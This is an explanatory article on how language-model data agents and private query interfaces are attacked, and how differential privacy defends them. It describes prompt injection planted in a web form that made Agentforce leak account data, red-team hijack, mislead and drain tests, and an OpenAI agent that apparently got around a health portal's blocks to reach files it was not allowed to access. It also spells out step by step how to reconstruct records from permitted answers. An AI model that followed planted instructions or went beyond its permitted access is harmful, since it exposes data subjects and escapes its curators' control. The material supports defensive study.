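# Attacks on private query interfaces by language-model agents, and the defences against them

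## Private query interfaces and the agents that use them

A query interface is a system that answers questions about a protected dataset, usually with counts, sums or averages, without handing over the records. A hospital might let researchers ask how many patients over 70 were readmitted within a month of surgery. A statistics office might let economists ask for the average income in a district. The organisation that holds the data and runs the interface is the curator, the people described in the records are the data subjects, and the person asking is the analyst.

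Instead of writing queries for the interface, an analyst can now type a request in plain English to a data agent. A data agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that plans, issues and interprets data queries over several steps. Agents save a great deal of work, but they also create new risks. An agent can help someone work out an individual's record, follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the data, use up limits that other analysts share, or report a wrong answer.

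The curator has to give useful answers to a data analyst who may misuse them. Encryption does not solve this problem because it keeps a message from everyone except the intended reader, and here the intended reader is the analyst, who, as Dwork (2011) puts it, is also the adversary.

### Why removing names does not suffice

Deleting names and identity numbers from a dataset is not enough to make it safe to share, as Dwork and Roth (2013) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. The remaining fields often identify a person. Postcode, date of birth and sex can be enough, as can the titles of three films and the rough dates on which someone watched them. An attacker looks for the same combination in a second dataset that includes names. Researchers identified the anonymised medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching them to the public voter register.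 Others identified some Netflix subscribers by matching viewing histories that Netflix had published for a competition to the Internet Movie Database.

An attacker may be able to learn about a person without finding that person's record. For example, if an urgent care centre's nameless records for one day list only a handful of complaints, a neighbour who saw someone walk in that day can narrow that person's diagnosis to that handful.

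A query interface releases no records, which prevents these attacks. But exact answers about groups still leak information. An analyst can combine several answers to work out one person's value, and with enough of them can rebuild much of the dataset. Curators therefore need a privacy guarantee that covers the answers and still holds when the analyst already knows a lot.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

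Differential privacy is a guarantee that the probability of any output changes by only a bounded factor when one person's data is added or removed. The formal version comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a revision of a paper they first presented in 2006. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an answer. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every such S,

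Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the bound. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but less accurate answers. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so an answer is almost equally likely with or without any given person's data. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. The mathematics does not determine the right value, and Dwork and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of policy.

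The definition rules out exact answers. If a curator always returns the true count, the answer "40" has probability 1 when the count is 40 and probability 0 when one of those people is missing from the data, and no finite number bounds the ratio of these probabilities. The procedure therefore has to be random.

The differential privacy bound does not depend on what an agent knows beforehand, even if the agent knows every record but one. Anything computed from a differentially private answer, without going back to the data, reveals no more about a person than the bound allows. Dwork and colleagues also state the definition for a whole conversation, in which an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. That version covers an agent that adapts its queries, provided the curator adds up the privacy loss of all the answers and stops at a fixed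 total.

### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The amount of noise an answer needs depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most one. A table of patient counts by age band also has sensitivity 1 if each patient falls into exactly one band. For a count of visits, the sensitivity is the largest number of visits one patient can have. For a sum, it is the largest amount one person can contribute, so a curator has to cap the contributions first. If treatment costs have no upper limit, for example, their sum has no finite sensitivity.

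The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to turn sensitivity into noise. The curator computes the true answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. Its density at y is

h(y) = (1 / 2λ) × e^(−|y| / λ), with λ = sensitivity / ε

The scale λ controls the spread of the Laplace noise, and the standard deviation is √2 times λ. Moving the centre of the noise curve by a distance d changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(d/λ). One person can move the true answer by at most the sensitivity, and the sensitivity divided by λ is ε, so the factor is at most e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

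For example, a hospital dataset contains 40 patients with a certain condition, and an analyst queries the count. The count has a sensitivity of 1, so with ε = 0.5 the Laplace noise has a scale of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 × √2, about 2.8. The analyst might receive 42.7 or 38.1. About 63% of answers fall within 2 of the true count, and 95% fall within 6, that is, between 34 and 46.

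If one of the forty patients is removed, the true count is 39, and the chance of an answer of 41 or higher falls from about 30.3% to about 18.4%. The ratio of these chances is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the largest the definition allows. An attacker who knows the other 39 patients, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is the fortieth, can be at most about 62% sure after seeing the answer.

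The same arithmetic for other values of epsilon shows what the curator is trading.

| Epsilon | Largest factor, e^ε | Noise scale for a count | Standard deviation | 95% of answers fall within | Highest certainty from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 | 14.1 | ±30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 2.8 | ±6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 1.4 | ±3 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.5 | 0.7 | ±1.5 | 88% |

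The noise does not grow with the dataset, so it matters less for larger counts. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of 2.8 is 70% of a count of 4, which makes the answer close to useless. It is 7% of a count of 40, which is tolerable for many purposes, and a negligible 0.07% of a count of 4,000. The relative error is larger for sums. If the curator caps each patient's treatment cost at £10,000, the scale at ε = 0.5 is £20,000 and the standard deviation is about £28,000. For forty patients who cost £5,000 each, that is 14% of the true total of £200,000.

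Fitting the noise to each question is also the main reason to run an interface instead of publishing a single sanitised dataset. Dwork and colleagues prove that a single release can answer every low-sensitivity question with any useful accuracy only if the number of records grows exponentially with the number of bits in each record, whereas an interface needs to answer only the questions people ask.

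### What the guarantee does not promise

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. In the usual example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary, a smoker, then pays more for insurance. Dwork points out that her premium rises whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. The finding may also help her if it leads her to join a programme to quit smoking. The insurer does learn something about Mary, but a definition of privacy that forbade such inferences would forbid most medical research.

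Differential privacy does not make answers correct. The curator deliberately makes them slightly wrong by adding noise, and the original records may contain errors that the noise does not correct. If the true count is 40 in two successive quarters, the gap between the two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 4, and a careless reader could mistake that gap for a trend. An agent may also count the wrong thing, and the noisy answer would still satisfy differential privacy.

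The guarantee covers only the procedure that produces the answers, not the agent, the analyst or the machine that stores the records. In slides on a draft of its guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone breaks into the server, and that noise affects small groups most. NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, partly in response to loose claims by vendors. It gives the example of a supplier who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. Differential privacy supports a weaker claim, and how much weaker depends on epsilon.

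### The data agent's loop

An ordinary chatbot takes a question and returns a reply, but an agent runs in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes how the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. A data agent's actions are mostly database queries, typically in SQL, the standard query language.

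A hospital manager might ask an agent whether readmissions after hip surgery have risen, and where. The agent plans to compare the last two quarters, then look for the wards and age groups behind any change. It queries the two quarterly counts and gets 31 and 40. It then queries both quarters for each of six wards, sees a jump on one ward, and queries both quarters for each of four age bands on that ward. Finally, it writes a paragraph with a chart. The manager has asked one question and read one report, but the database has returned 22 counts (2 + 12 + 8), all chosen by the agent.

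Commercial products already work like this. Databricks, a data-warehouse company, has a product called Genie that answers questions about a firm's tables. Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces* describes a mode that creates and refines a research plan, runs several SQL queries and learns from each result until it has enough evidence. Databricks' *Genie Code* describes the company's coding assistant as an autonomous agent that plans solutions, runs code, uses the outputs to improve its results and fixes errors automatically. By default, a second AI system, a classifier, approves the assistant's actions.

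Google offers something similar in its data warehouse, BigQuery. According to Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview*, a BigQuery data agent consists of one or more knowledge sources, such as tables and views, and a set of instructions for processing them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google opens BigQuery conversational analytics to users* that the service became generally available around the start of July 2026. It runs multi-step analyses for both business and technical users.

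How autonomous a system is matters for privacy. When a system translates one question into one query, the user could in principle read that query. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that a more autonomous agent chooses which sources to join, retrieves more than it returns and combines results across steps, and that no person inspects each action.

### Two ways to connect an agent

A curator who wants to offer an agent can choose between two basic designs, and most attacks on data agents work differently in each.

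In the raw-table design, the agent connects directly to the tables, and its instructions contain the privacy rules, such as reporting only totals and never revealing a named patient. If the manager asks how many patients have the condition, the agent can run an exact count and get 40, or it can fetch all 40 rows and count them. Fetching the rows puts 40 patients' details in the model's working text, and only the model's compliance with its instructions keeps them out of the report. Checking the final report is not enough, because sensitive data can escape along the way. Lahjouji and Colaco list other places where this can happen, including the query, the retrieved rows, the arguments the agent passes to other tools and the notes it saves to memory.

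Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents and two commercial services in *Data Agents Under Attack* and found weaknesses relevant to this design. As query results fill the model's limited context, they can crowd out the rules in its instructions, and the agent may then run a query it refused at the start of the session. Many deployments also connect the agent through one shared account with wider rights than most users have, so the database cannot identify the user behind each query. The rules usually apply to one query at a time, so they miss what several individually harmless answers reveal together.

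In 25 tests per system, attacks on the first weakness succeeded 24% of the time on BigQuery, never on Databricks, and 64% of the time on the most vulnerable open-source agent. Written rules clearly help, since Databricks' agent often cited the policy it had to follow when it refused. But no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of around one in ten, and an attacker can usually try more than 25 times.

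Both commercial services also had controls outside the model, since the researchers tested them under the platforms' own access permissions. Such permissions decide which tables and rows a user may read, but they do not limit what someone can infer from the totals.

In the interface-only design, the agent has no connection to the tables and can only send queries to the protected interface and read the answers. When the manager asks for the same count, the curator's code computes 40, adds noise of scale 2, records that the query has used 0.5 of epsilon, and returns 42.7. The forty rows never reach the model. A request to list the patients fails, even if the agent is persuaded or confused, because the interface has no query that returns a row.

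Because later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, the bound holds even if the curator cannot trust the agent's reasoning, memory or intentions. An agent under an attacker's control can still choose the most revealing queries, but it can learn no more than the total epsilon allows any analyst to learn. This holds only if the curator's code is correct, the total epsilon is small enough to give a meaningful limit, and the agent has no other route to the records, such as an export of the same table in a shared folder.

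A private query interface makes an agent less useful. The agent cannot read doctors' free-text notes or look at a few odd rows to see why a total seems off, and the figures it gets for small groups are unreliable. Analysts whose job is to clean data need to see the rows, so some version of the raw-table design will remain in use for them.

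## Who attacks, from where, and to what end

Harm can come from four sources, however a curator connects the agent. A user can direct the agent to attack the data. An outsider can plant text that the agent later reads. An agent with an ordinary task can send far more queries than the task needs, or it can make mistakes. Only the user and the outsider intend harm, but an accidental leak harms a patient as much as a deliberate one.

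What a party can see and change limits the harm it can do.

| Source of harm | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The agent's replies, and sometimes its queries and intermediate tables | The requests, over as many turns as the session allows |
| Outsider | Nothing, unless the agent sends something out | Text in places the agent reads, such as web forms, emails and uploaded files |
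| Over-querying agent | Whatever its database account may read | The choice and number of queries, and so how much of any shared limit remains |
| Mistaken agent | Whatever its database account may read | The report, and the records too if it has permission to write |

Wang and colleagues assume that neither kind of attacker can alter the model, the agent's code, the curator's policies or the database software, so every attack must arrive through a request or data. The malicious user may be an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. The malicious user and the outsider can work together but seldom need to, because an innocent colleague's routine question can trigger an attack through text that the outsider planted weeks earlier.

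For Lahjouji and Colaco, the attackers also include tool suppliers who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and other agents that an attacker has compromised. Both may see queries and retrieved rows that never appear in the final report.

### The malicious user

*SwarmLeak* (2026) tested whether attackers could extract protected data from agents that had an explicit confidentiality policy. Four of the five models attacked disclosed protected fields. Groups of attackers did no better than single attackers with the same total allowance of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a curator has to worry about one persistent user as much as an organised team.

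The agents retrieved protected data more often than they disclosed it. GLM had a retrieval rate of 64.3% against single attackers but disclosed data only once. As in the raw-table design, only the model's compliance protected the data it had retrieved. Muse Glimmer, the one model that never disclosed anything, also had the lowest retrieval rate, at 9.5%.

A user can also learn how the database is organised. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports ten cases in which testers of two company analytics agents used social engineering (deceiving a system's operator, here the agent, instead of breaking in) to extract details such as table structures. This exposes no records, but a column name can reveal that a hospital keeps a list of patients with a particular infection, and it helps an attacker choose the next query.

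### The outsider

An outsider can write to the agent but has no direct way to read its replies. *SalesBleed*, a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that the security firm Zenity Labs published in September 2026, shows how an attacker can get around this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attacker hid instructions in a public form of the kind companies use to collect sales enquiries, and the form's contents went straight into the customer database. When a company's agent later processed that record as part of its normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up account data such as company names and deal sizes, and leaked it through the lookups computers make to find web addresses. The attacker never logged in, and no employee clicked on anything.

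Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August by closing the route through which data could leave. A year earlier, another firm, Noma Security, found a flaw in the same product that attackers could exploit through the same form (The Hacker News, 2025). Zenity's researchers argue that any agent is exposed if it reads records from strangers, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data.

The interface-only design removes much of the agent's exposure to text written by outsiders, because the agent never reads the rows that would contain it. The agent may still read column descriptions and uploaded documents, which outsiders may be able to write to.

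### The agent that sends too many queries

Agents explore a database by trial and error. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at 22 tasks that required it to combine two databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, of which only 1.26 tried to answer the whole question. The rest mostly looked at tables and columns or tried out part of the query. Hints about where to look cut the average to 10.38 queries per attempt.

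Redundant exploratory queries waste computing time on an ordinary database, and on a private query interface they can also waste privacy budget. If 12 exploratory counts use 0.5 of epsilon each, they use 6 in total, when a careful analyst might have needed only one count. Looking up table names would use no epsilon if the names are public. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues made 50 independent attempts at each task, and often fewer than 10–20% of the component steps in the resulting queries were distinct. Every repeat would use more epsilon unless the curator stores and reuses answers.

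An agent can also go beyond the queries it is permitted to send. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way around the portal's blocks. The defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. But the government's systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September.

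### The agent that makes mistakes

Agents often get data questions wrong with no attacker present. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from a study of companies in six industries, in which the best agent answered only 57% of the questions correctly on its first try. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Raghavan, 2026) gives two typical faults: using a table other than the official source and applying the wrong date window. A hospital manager who asked about last quarter's readmissions would see a fluent paragraph in either case, with nothing to show that the figure came from an unofficial table or covered the wrong months.

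Mistakes can disclose data too. In *OfficePrism* (2026), the best system failed 101 of 420 office tasks, and 24% of the faults in its answers were extra items, often because a slightly wrong filter had returned too many entries. If the entries were patient records, any extra one would be a leak. Mistakes can also damage the records. Among the failures that involved the database, 60% were writes to the wrong record or writes of the wrong value.

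Designers disagree about whom to guard against. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems that let users control what an agent may do. Ten treat the agent as well-meaning but fallible, and six have no stated threat model.

### Three goals

An attacker can want to disclose protected data, to make the agent give wrong answers, or to use up resources.

Disclosure attacks target the controls on what may leave the database: access permissions, written policies and, on a private interface, the noise and the privacy budget (the total epsilon the curator allows before the interface stops answering). Attacks that cause wrong answers target the material the agent reads and the way it chooses between conflicting sources. Resource attacks target the database engine, the model's supply of tokens and any limit that analysts share, including the privacy budget.

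Differential privacy protects only against disclosure, and a fixed privacy budget gives an attacker one more resource to exhaust.

The same three outcomes can occur without an attacker. An agent with a faulty filter can accidentally cause disclosure, which was the Agentforce outsider's goal. An agent that repeats the same count 12 times uses as much of the budget as a saboteur who does so deliberately.

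### How Wang and colleagues tested six agents

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these attacks on data agents. They started from eight vulnerabilities. The previous section described three of them: the agent forgets its rules as its context fills, it connects through a shared account with wide rights, and its policies check one query at a time. Two more are that the agent has no rule for choosing between conflicting sources and does not check where content came from. For example, it may follow an instruction in a planted file to multiply revenue by 1.5, even if the column description says to use revenue as stored.

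The other three arise when the agent runs its queries. It may start a query without checking that it needs a huge amount of computation. Comparing every customer with every other in a table of 30 million, for example, produces up to 900 trillion pairs. It may also get different results from two programming languages and keep trying to reconcile them. A defect rate of 37 in 1,000 is 0 in SQL, which drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, and 0.037 in Python. Finally, it may run one query after another with no stopping point, even though each needs little computation.

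From these vulnerabilities the researchers derived 14 attack techniques and sorted them by goal. Their labels for the goals are *hijack*, *mislead* and *drain*.

| Goal | Techniques | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 6 | The attack has any unauthorised effect, even within a single reply |
| Mislead | 4 | The agent's figure falls within 10% of the attacker's target |
| Drain | 4 | The request uses more than five times the tokens or running time of a harmless one |

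Hijacking is broader than disclosure, so a hijack rate does not measure how often privacy is breached. Hijacking includes running an attacker's code, which may reveal nothing about anyone, and successes range from one improper reply to a program that keeps running on the host machine.

For each technique, a language model wrote five attack templates, and the researchers fitted each template to five databases from a public benchmark, using the real table and column names. This produced 25 payloads (individual test attacks) per technique, 350 in all. The researchers finalised the payloads before running any of them, so they could not tune the attacks to the results.

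The researchers ran all 350 payloads on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and on Databricks' Genie Code. Google's BigQuery agent supports only SQL, so they left out three techniques and ran the remaining 275 payloads on it. They then repeated the 350 on DB-GPT with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 tests. They tested the two commercial services, from Databricks and Google, in May 2026.

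Attackers could exploit at least five of the eight vulnerabilities on every system. At least 13 of the 14 techniques worked against each of DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. DataInterpreter did better, mainly because it often failed to connect to the database. At least one payload succeeded for nine of the 14 techniques on Databricks, and for nine of the 11 on BigQuery. Databricks' agent resisted 149 of 150 hijack payloads but was much weaker against false evidence and wasteful requests.

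### How far to trust the figures

With 25 payloads per technique, each success changes a system's measured attack success rate by 4 percentage points. Zero successes in 25 is consistent with a true rate of about 11%, since a technique with that rate would fail all 25 times in about one experiment in 20. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success.

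Rates in the middle of the range are even less certain. Ten successes in 25 is a rate of 40%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 59%. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of company agents with 24 runs per agent, has the same problem and states in its limitations section that the data do not support most of the differences between agents. Comparisons between two systems on one technique are also uncertain. If two equally vulnerable systems had three successes between them, all three would be against the same system nearly a quarter of the time.

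The 25 payloads are also not independent trials, because they come from five templates. If each template works on every database or on none, the test amounts to five trials, and zero successes in five trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 45%. The effective number of trials is probably between five and 25.

The results also depend on how success is defined. A correct answer would count as a successful *mislead* attack if the attacker's target lay within 10% of the truth. The threshold of five for *drain* attacks is a judgement. One technique succeeded against DeepAnalyze every time with a threshold of two, 68% of the time at five and 8% at 20. Wang and colleagues report these alternatives and find that the same two agents are the most exposed to *drain* attacks at each threshold.

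Results pooled over all 350 payloads are firmer and show that the choice of model matters a great deal. DataInterpreter, DB-GPT and LAMBDA all ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepAnalyze has its own small model. On DB-GPT, the published rates add up to 126 successes in 350 (36%) with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 with GPT-5.2 and 58 with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash (17% to 18%). Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model redistributes the risk without removing it. That is true technique by technique, but the change also halved the overall rate, which is far more than chance would explain. The differences among the three better models are too small to be meaningful.

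Newer models have superseded all four. *SynthCorp* (2026), a later benchmark of data agents, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Google's Flash line has reached version 3.8, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2. The newer models may resist more of these attacks. But Opus 5.5 is also the best of *SynthCorp*'s three models at planning multi-step searches and recovering from SQL errors, which would help a malicious user as much as an honest one. The percentages from May 2026 are therefore a poor guide to current products. A new model does not remove the shared accounts and missing cost checks, because they are features of the software around it.

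The *hijack* tests include two techniques that reconstruct protected records from individually permitted queries. The researchers say these attacks exploit the absence of output-level privacy controls, such as minimum group sizes, limits on the number of queries, or differential privacy. The success rates apply to agents that give exact answers, not to a working differentially private interface. The *drain* tests measure tokens and running time, not epsilon, so they do not show how quickly an attacker could exhaust a privacy budget.

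## Working out one person's data from permitted answers

Attacks that combine individually permitted queries are decades older than language models, and most need only some arithmetic. There are four main kinds.

| Attack | Method | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Differencing | Subtract the answers to two permitted queries whose groups differ by one person | That person's value |
| Averaging | Collect many noisy answers to the same question and take the mean | The true answer behind the noise |
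| Reconstruction | Combine many permitted answers about overlapping groups | A large part of the hidden records |
| Membership inference | Check whether the answers fit a dataset that includes a particular person better than one that does not | Whether that person is in the data |

Attackers often combine them. Averaging reveals nothing about an individual, for example, but it removes the noise that would spoil a differencing attack.

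Membership inference, which determines whether someone is in a dataset, usually reveals the least. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that it is weaker than learning a confidential value, unless everyone in the dataset has the same value. For example, if everyone in a dataset has the same disease, learning that a neighbour is in it reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. The neighbour can often deny being in the data, because someone else may have the same age, sex and postcode. The denial becomes less plausible as the attacker learns more about the neighbour, because fewer people fit the description.

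### Subtracting one answer from another

Suppose a company lets managers query the total salary of any group of at least ten staff. A manager queries the total for a department of 41 people and gets £2,870,000. The same query without one person gives £2,790,000, so that person earns £80,000. The interface permits both queries because each group is well above the minimum size, and neither total alone reveals anyone's salary.

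The manager can single out the person without naming her, using any description that fits only her, such as her job title and the year she joined. If she leaves the company, the manager can send the same query before and after her departure and subtract one answer from the other, provided nobody else's pay has changed.

A curator who refuses queries about small groups could also refuse queries that leave out only a few people. Otherwise, an attacker can query the total for everyone, then for everyone except the target, and subtract. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, assumed an interface with both limits, which answered only queries about at least k and at most n − k of the n people in the database. They showed that an attacker can almost always get around both limits by padding a forbidden query with people who have nothing to do with the target.

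Their example is a fictional college database of 12 people with k = 2, so the interface answers queries about groups of 2 to 10. The attacker knows that Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor and wants to know her salary. The interface refuses a query about female computer science professors because it covers one person. It answers these four:

| Permitted query | People | Total salaries |
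|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The last two groups together contain all 12 people once and Dodd a second time. Their salaries add up to $209,000. The men's and women's salaries add up to $194,000, which is the total for everyone, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. The same calculation on the head counts gives 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, so the description fits only one person.

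Denning and colleagues call the padding group, here the men, a general tracker. Any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can be one, and the attacker can reuse it to get the answer to every other forbidden query. An earlier version, by Schlörer, needed a new tracker for each target. In a hospital with 10,000 patients (n) and a minimum group size of 10 (k), any characteristic shared by between 20 and 9,980 patients would work, so the attacker could use the patients' sex.

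A general tracker cannot exist if the minimum group size is more than a quarter of the database. This hospital would have to refuse every query about fewer than 2,500 patients, which would rule out most medical research. Denning and colleagues warn that even a database without a general tracker is not necessarily secure.

### Averaging away the noise

The tracker attack relies on exact answers. If the company caps salaries at £100,000 and adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 to each total, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about £283,000. The noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of £400,000, which easily hides a salary of £80,000.

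But the attacker can repeat the query. If the interface draws fresh noise for every answer, averaging m answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m, because the errors partly cancel. For a count with noise of standard deviation 2.8, the mean of 100 answers is typically within about 0.28 of the truth. An attacker who wants to know whether a count is 39 or 40 can check which side of 39.5 the mean falls on. This is right about 96% of the time, compared with 61% for a single answer.

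Estimating the salary takes more work. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference from £400,000 to £10,000 takes 1,600 answers to each of the two queries, or 3,200 in all. Collecting them would be tedious for a person but easy for a program. However, a curator who enforced a reasonable privacy budget would stop answering long before then.

The system can instead store each answer and return the same number whenever the same query arrives. Exact repeats then reveal nothing new, but the attacker can reword the query. If the database records ages in whole years, "over 69" and "70 or older" select the same patients. The attacker can also add the number of men to the number of women to get another estimate of the total, with its own noise. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) mentions that the defence can also fail if storage is faulty or if curators run several copies of a system,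 each drawing its own noise.

### Reconstructing a whole column

A differencing attack finds one person's value at a time, whereas a reconstruction attack recovers many people's values at once. If the interface gives exact answers, simple algebra is enough for reconstruction. Suppose three patients, A, B and C, each either have a condition (1) or do not (0), and the interface refuses queries about fewer than two people. It returns a count of 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. A and C must therefore have the condition, and B must not.

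Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that adding a little noise to the answers does not prevent an attacker from working out individuals' data. They model a database as a column of n bits, one for each person, which might record whether each patient has HIV. A query can select any subset of the people, and the interface returns the number of 1s in that subset with an error of at most E.

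The theorem applies when E is much smaller than √n, meaning that E/√n shrinks towards zero as n grows. An attacker can then efficiently recover all but a small fraction of the bits, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with n. An attacker with unlimited time who could query every subset would succeed against much larger errors, as long as they were small compared with n.

The efficient attack uses a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints built from sums. It has five steps:

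1. Choose many random subsets, with a coin toss to decide whether each person is in each subset, and query the count for each one.
2. Create one unknown for each person, which can take any value from 0 to 1.
3. For each query, require the unknowns in its subset to add up to within E of the interface's answer.
4. Solve the linear program to find any set of values that satisfies every constraint.
5. Round each value to 0 or 1.

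The attack allows fractions because computers can solve such problems quickly, while a search restricted to whole numbers may take impractically long.

The true column always satisfies the constraints, so a solution exists. The harder part is proving that no very different column also satisfies them. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, and a candidate column is wrong about 1,000 of them, with 500 false 1s and 500 false 0s. This is the hardest case to detect, because the total is correct. A random subset contains roughly half the errors, but rarely equal numbers of each kind. The candidate's count for the subset typically differs from the true count by about 16 (the standard deviation, which is half the square root of 1,000).

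If E is 3, any gap larger than 6 rules out the candidate, because the interface's answer cannot be within 3 of both counts. About 70% of random subsets produce such a gap, so a candidate with this many errors has almost no chance of remaining possible after thousands of queries. The typical gap grows in proportion to √n, so the noise needed to hide it must grow at the same rate.

The theorem holds however the interface chooses its errors. An interface that answers enough of these queries with errors well below √n will reveal almost the whole column. The curator therefore has to add more noise or answer fewer queries. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, an error that is tolerable on a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 40 useless.

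Domingo-Ferrer cautions that the theorem does not mean an attacker can uniquely reconstruct every database, because many databases may be compatible with the same statistics. This argument is strong for a fixed set of published tables but weaker for a query interface, where the attacker chooses the queries and can keep sending them until the remaining candidate databases are nearly identical.

### The attacks on Diffix

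Diffix, a commercial system from the start-up Aircloak, was a practical test of these ideas. It sat between the analyst and the database and promised unlimited queries with little noise, but it did not offer differential privacy. Its designer, Paul Francis, presented this as a deliberate trade-off. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Paul Francis launches first-ever anonymization bounty program*, he describes an empirical approach that gives high utility but leaves uncertainty about how well it protects people, and he offers the bounty programme as a way to build confidence.

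Diffix used what its designers called sticky noise. Each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", added two random numbers to the answer, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first, called static noise, depended only on the condition, so repeating a query gave the same answer. The second, called dynamic noise, also depended on exactly which people the query selected, so it changed if one person joined or left the group. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes one version of the system, static noise was meant to stop averaging attacks and dynamic noise to stop differencing attacks. A query with three conditions had six random numbers, with a combined standard deviation of about 2.4. Diffix also suppressed counts below a randomly varying threshold that averaged 4.

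Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix during Aircloak's first bounty programme, which ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and offered prizes of up to $5,000. They targeted a real dataset of 827 loans from a Czech bank, hosted in a test environment. Knowing only the clients' identification numbers, they tried to learn which loans had a particular status.

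The main difficulty in the attack was choosing random subsets of clients. Listing a subset person by person would take many conditions, and each would add noise. The attack instead used a single arithmetic condition on the identification number, which included or excluded clients in an effectively arbitrary pattern. With conditions for the range of clients and the loan status, the noise had a standard deviation of only 4.

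Cohen and Nissim sent Diffix 3,500 queries about a range containing 73 loans and solved a linear program. The original program assumes a maximum error, but the noise in Diffix had no maximum, so they used a later variant that finds the loan statuses with the smallest total error across all the answers. It recovered the status of every loan. They repeated the attack on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans, using 3,500 queries each time, and again recovered every status.

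They probably needed fewer queries. In their simulations with 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. More noise would have made the attack less accurate, but with 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation reached 7. The attacker's knowledge of the identification numbers was also less important than it seems. In another simulation, the method searched 100 possible numbers and found 11 of the 12 that belonged to clients, with no false positives.

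*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses the noise in query answers to learn one person's secret attribute. Suppose an attacker knows several facts that together fit only Bob, and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker sends two counting queries with the same conditions, including "has HIV", except that one also uses a known fact to exclude Bob. The static noise for the shared conditions is the same in both answers, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

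The remaining difference depends on whether Bob has HIV. If he does not, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical and the dynamic noise for the shared conditions cancels too. If he does, the groups differ by one person and the dynamic noise does not cancel. With five known facts, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 if Bob does not have HIV and 3.5 if he does. The design meant to hide a one-person difference therefore made it easier to detect.

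The attacker needs several independent differences to estimate their spread, but sticky noise stays the same when a query is repeated. Gadotti and colleagues got around this by adding conditions to the queries that did not change whom they selected but produced new noise. Their strongest version, the cloning attack, used such conditions to widen the gap between the two cases. On four real datasets, it inferred the secret attribute of at least 93% of users with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per user. A version limited to 32 queries per user targeted 55.4% of users and was right 91.7% of the time.

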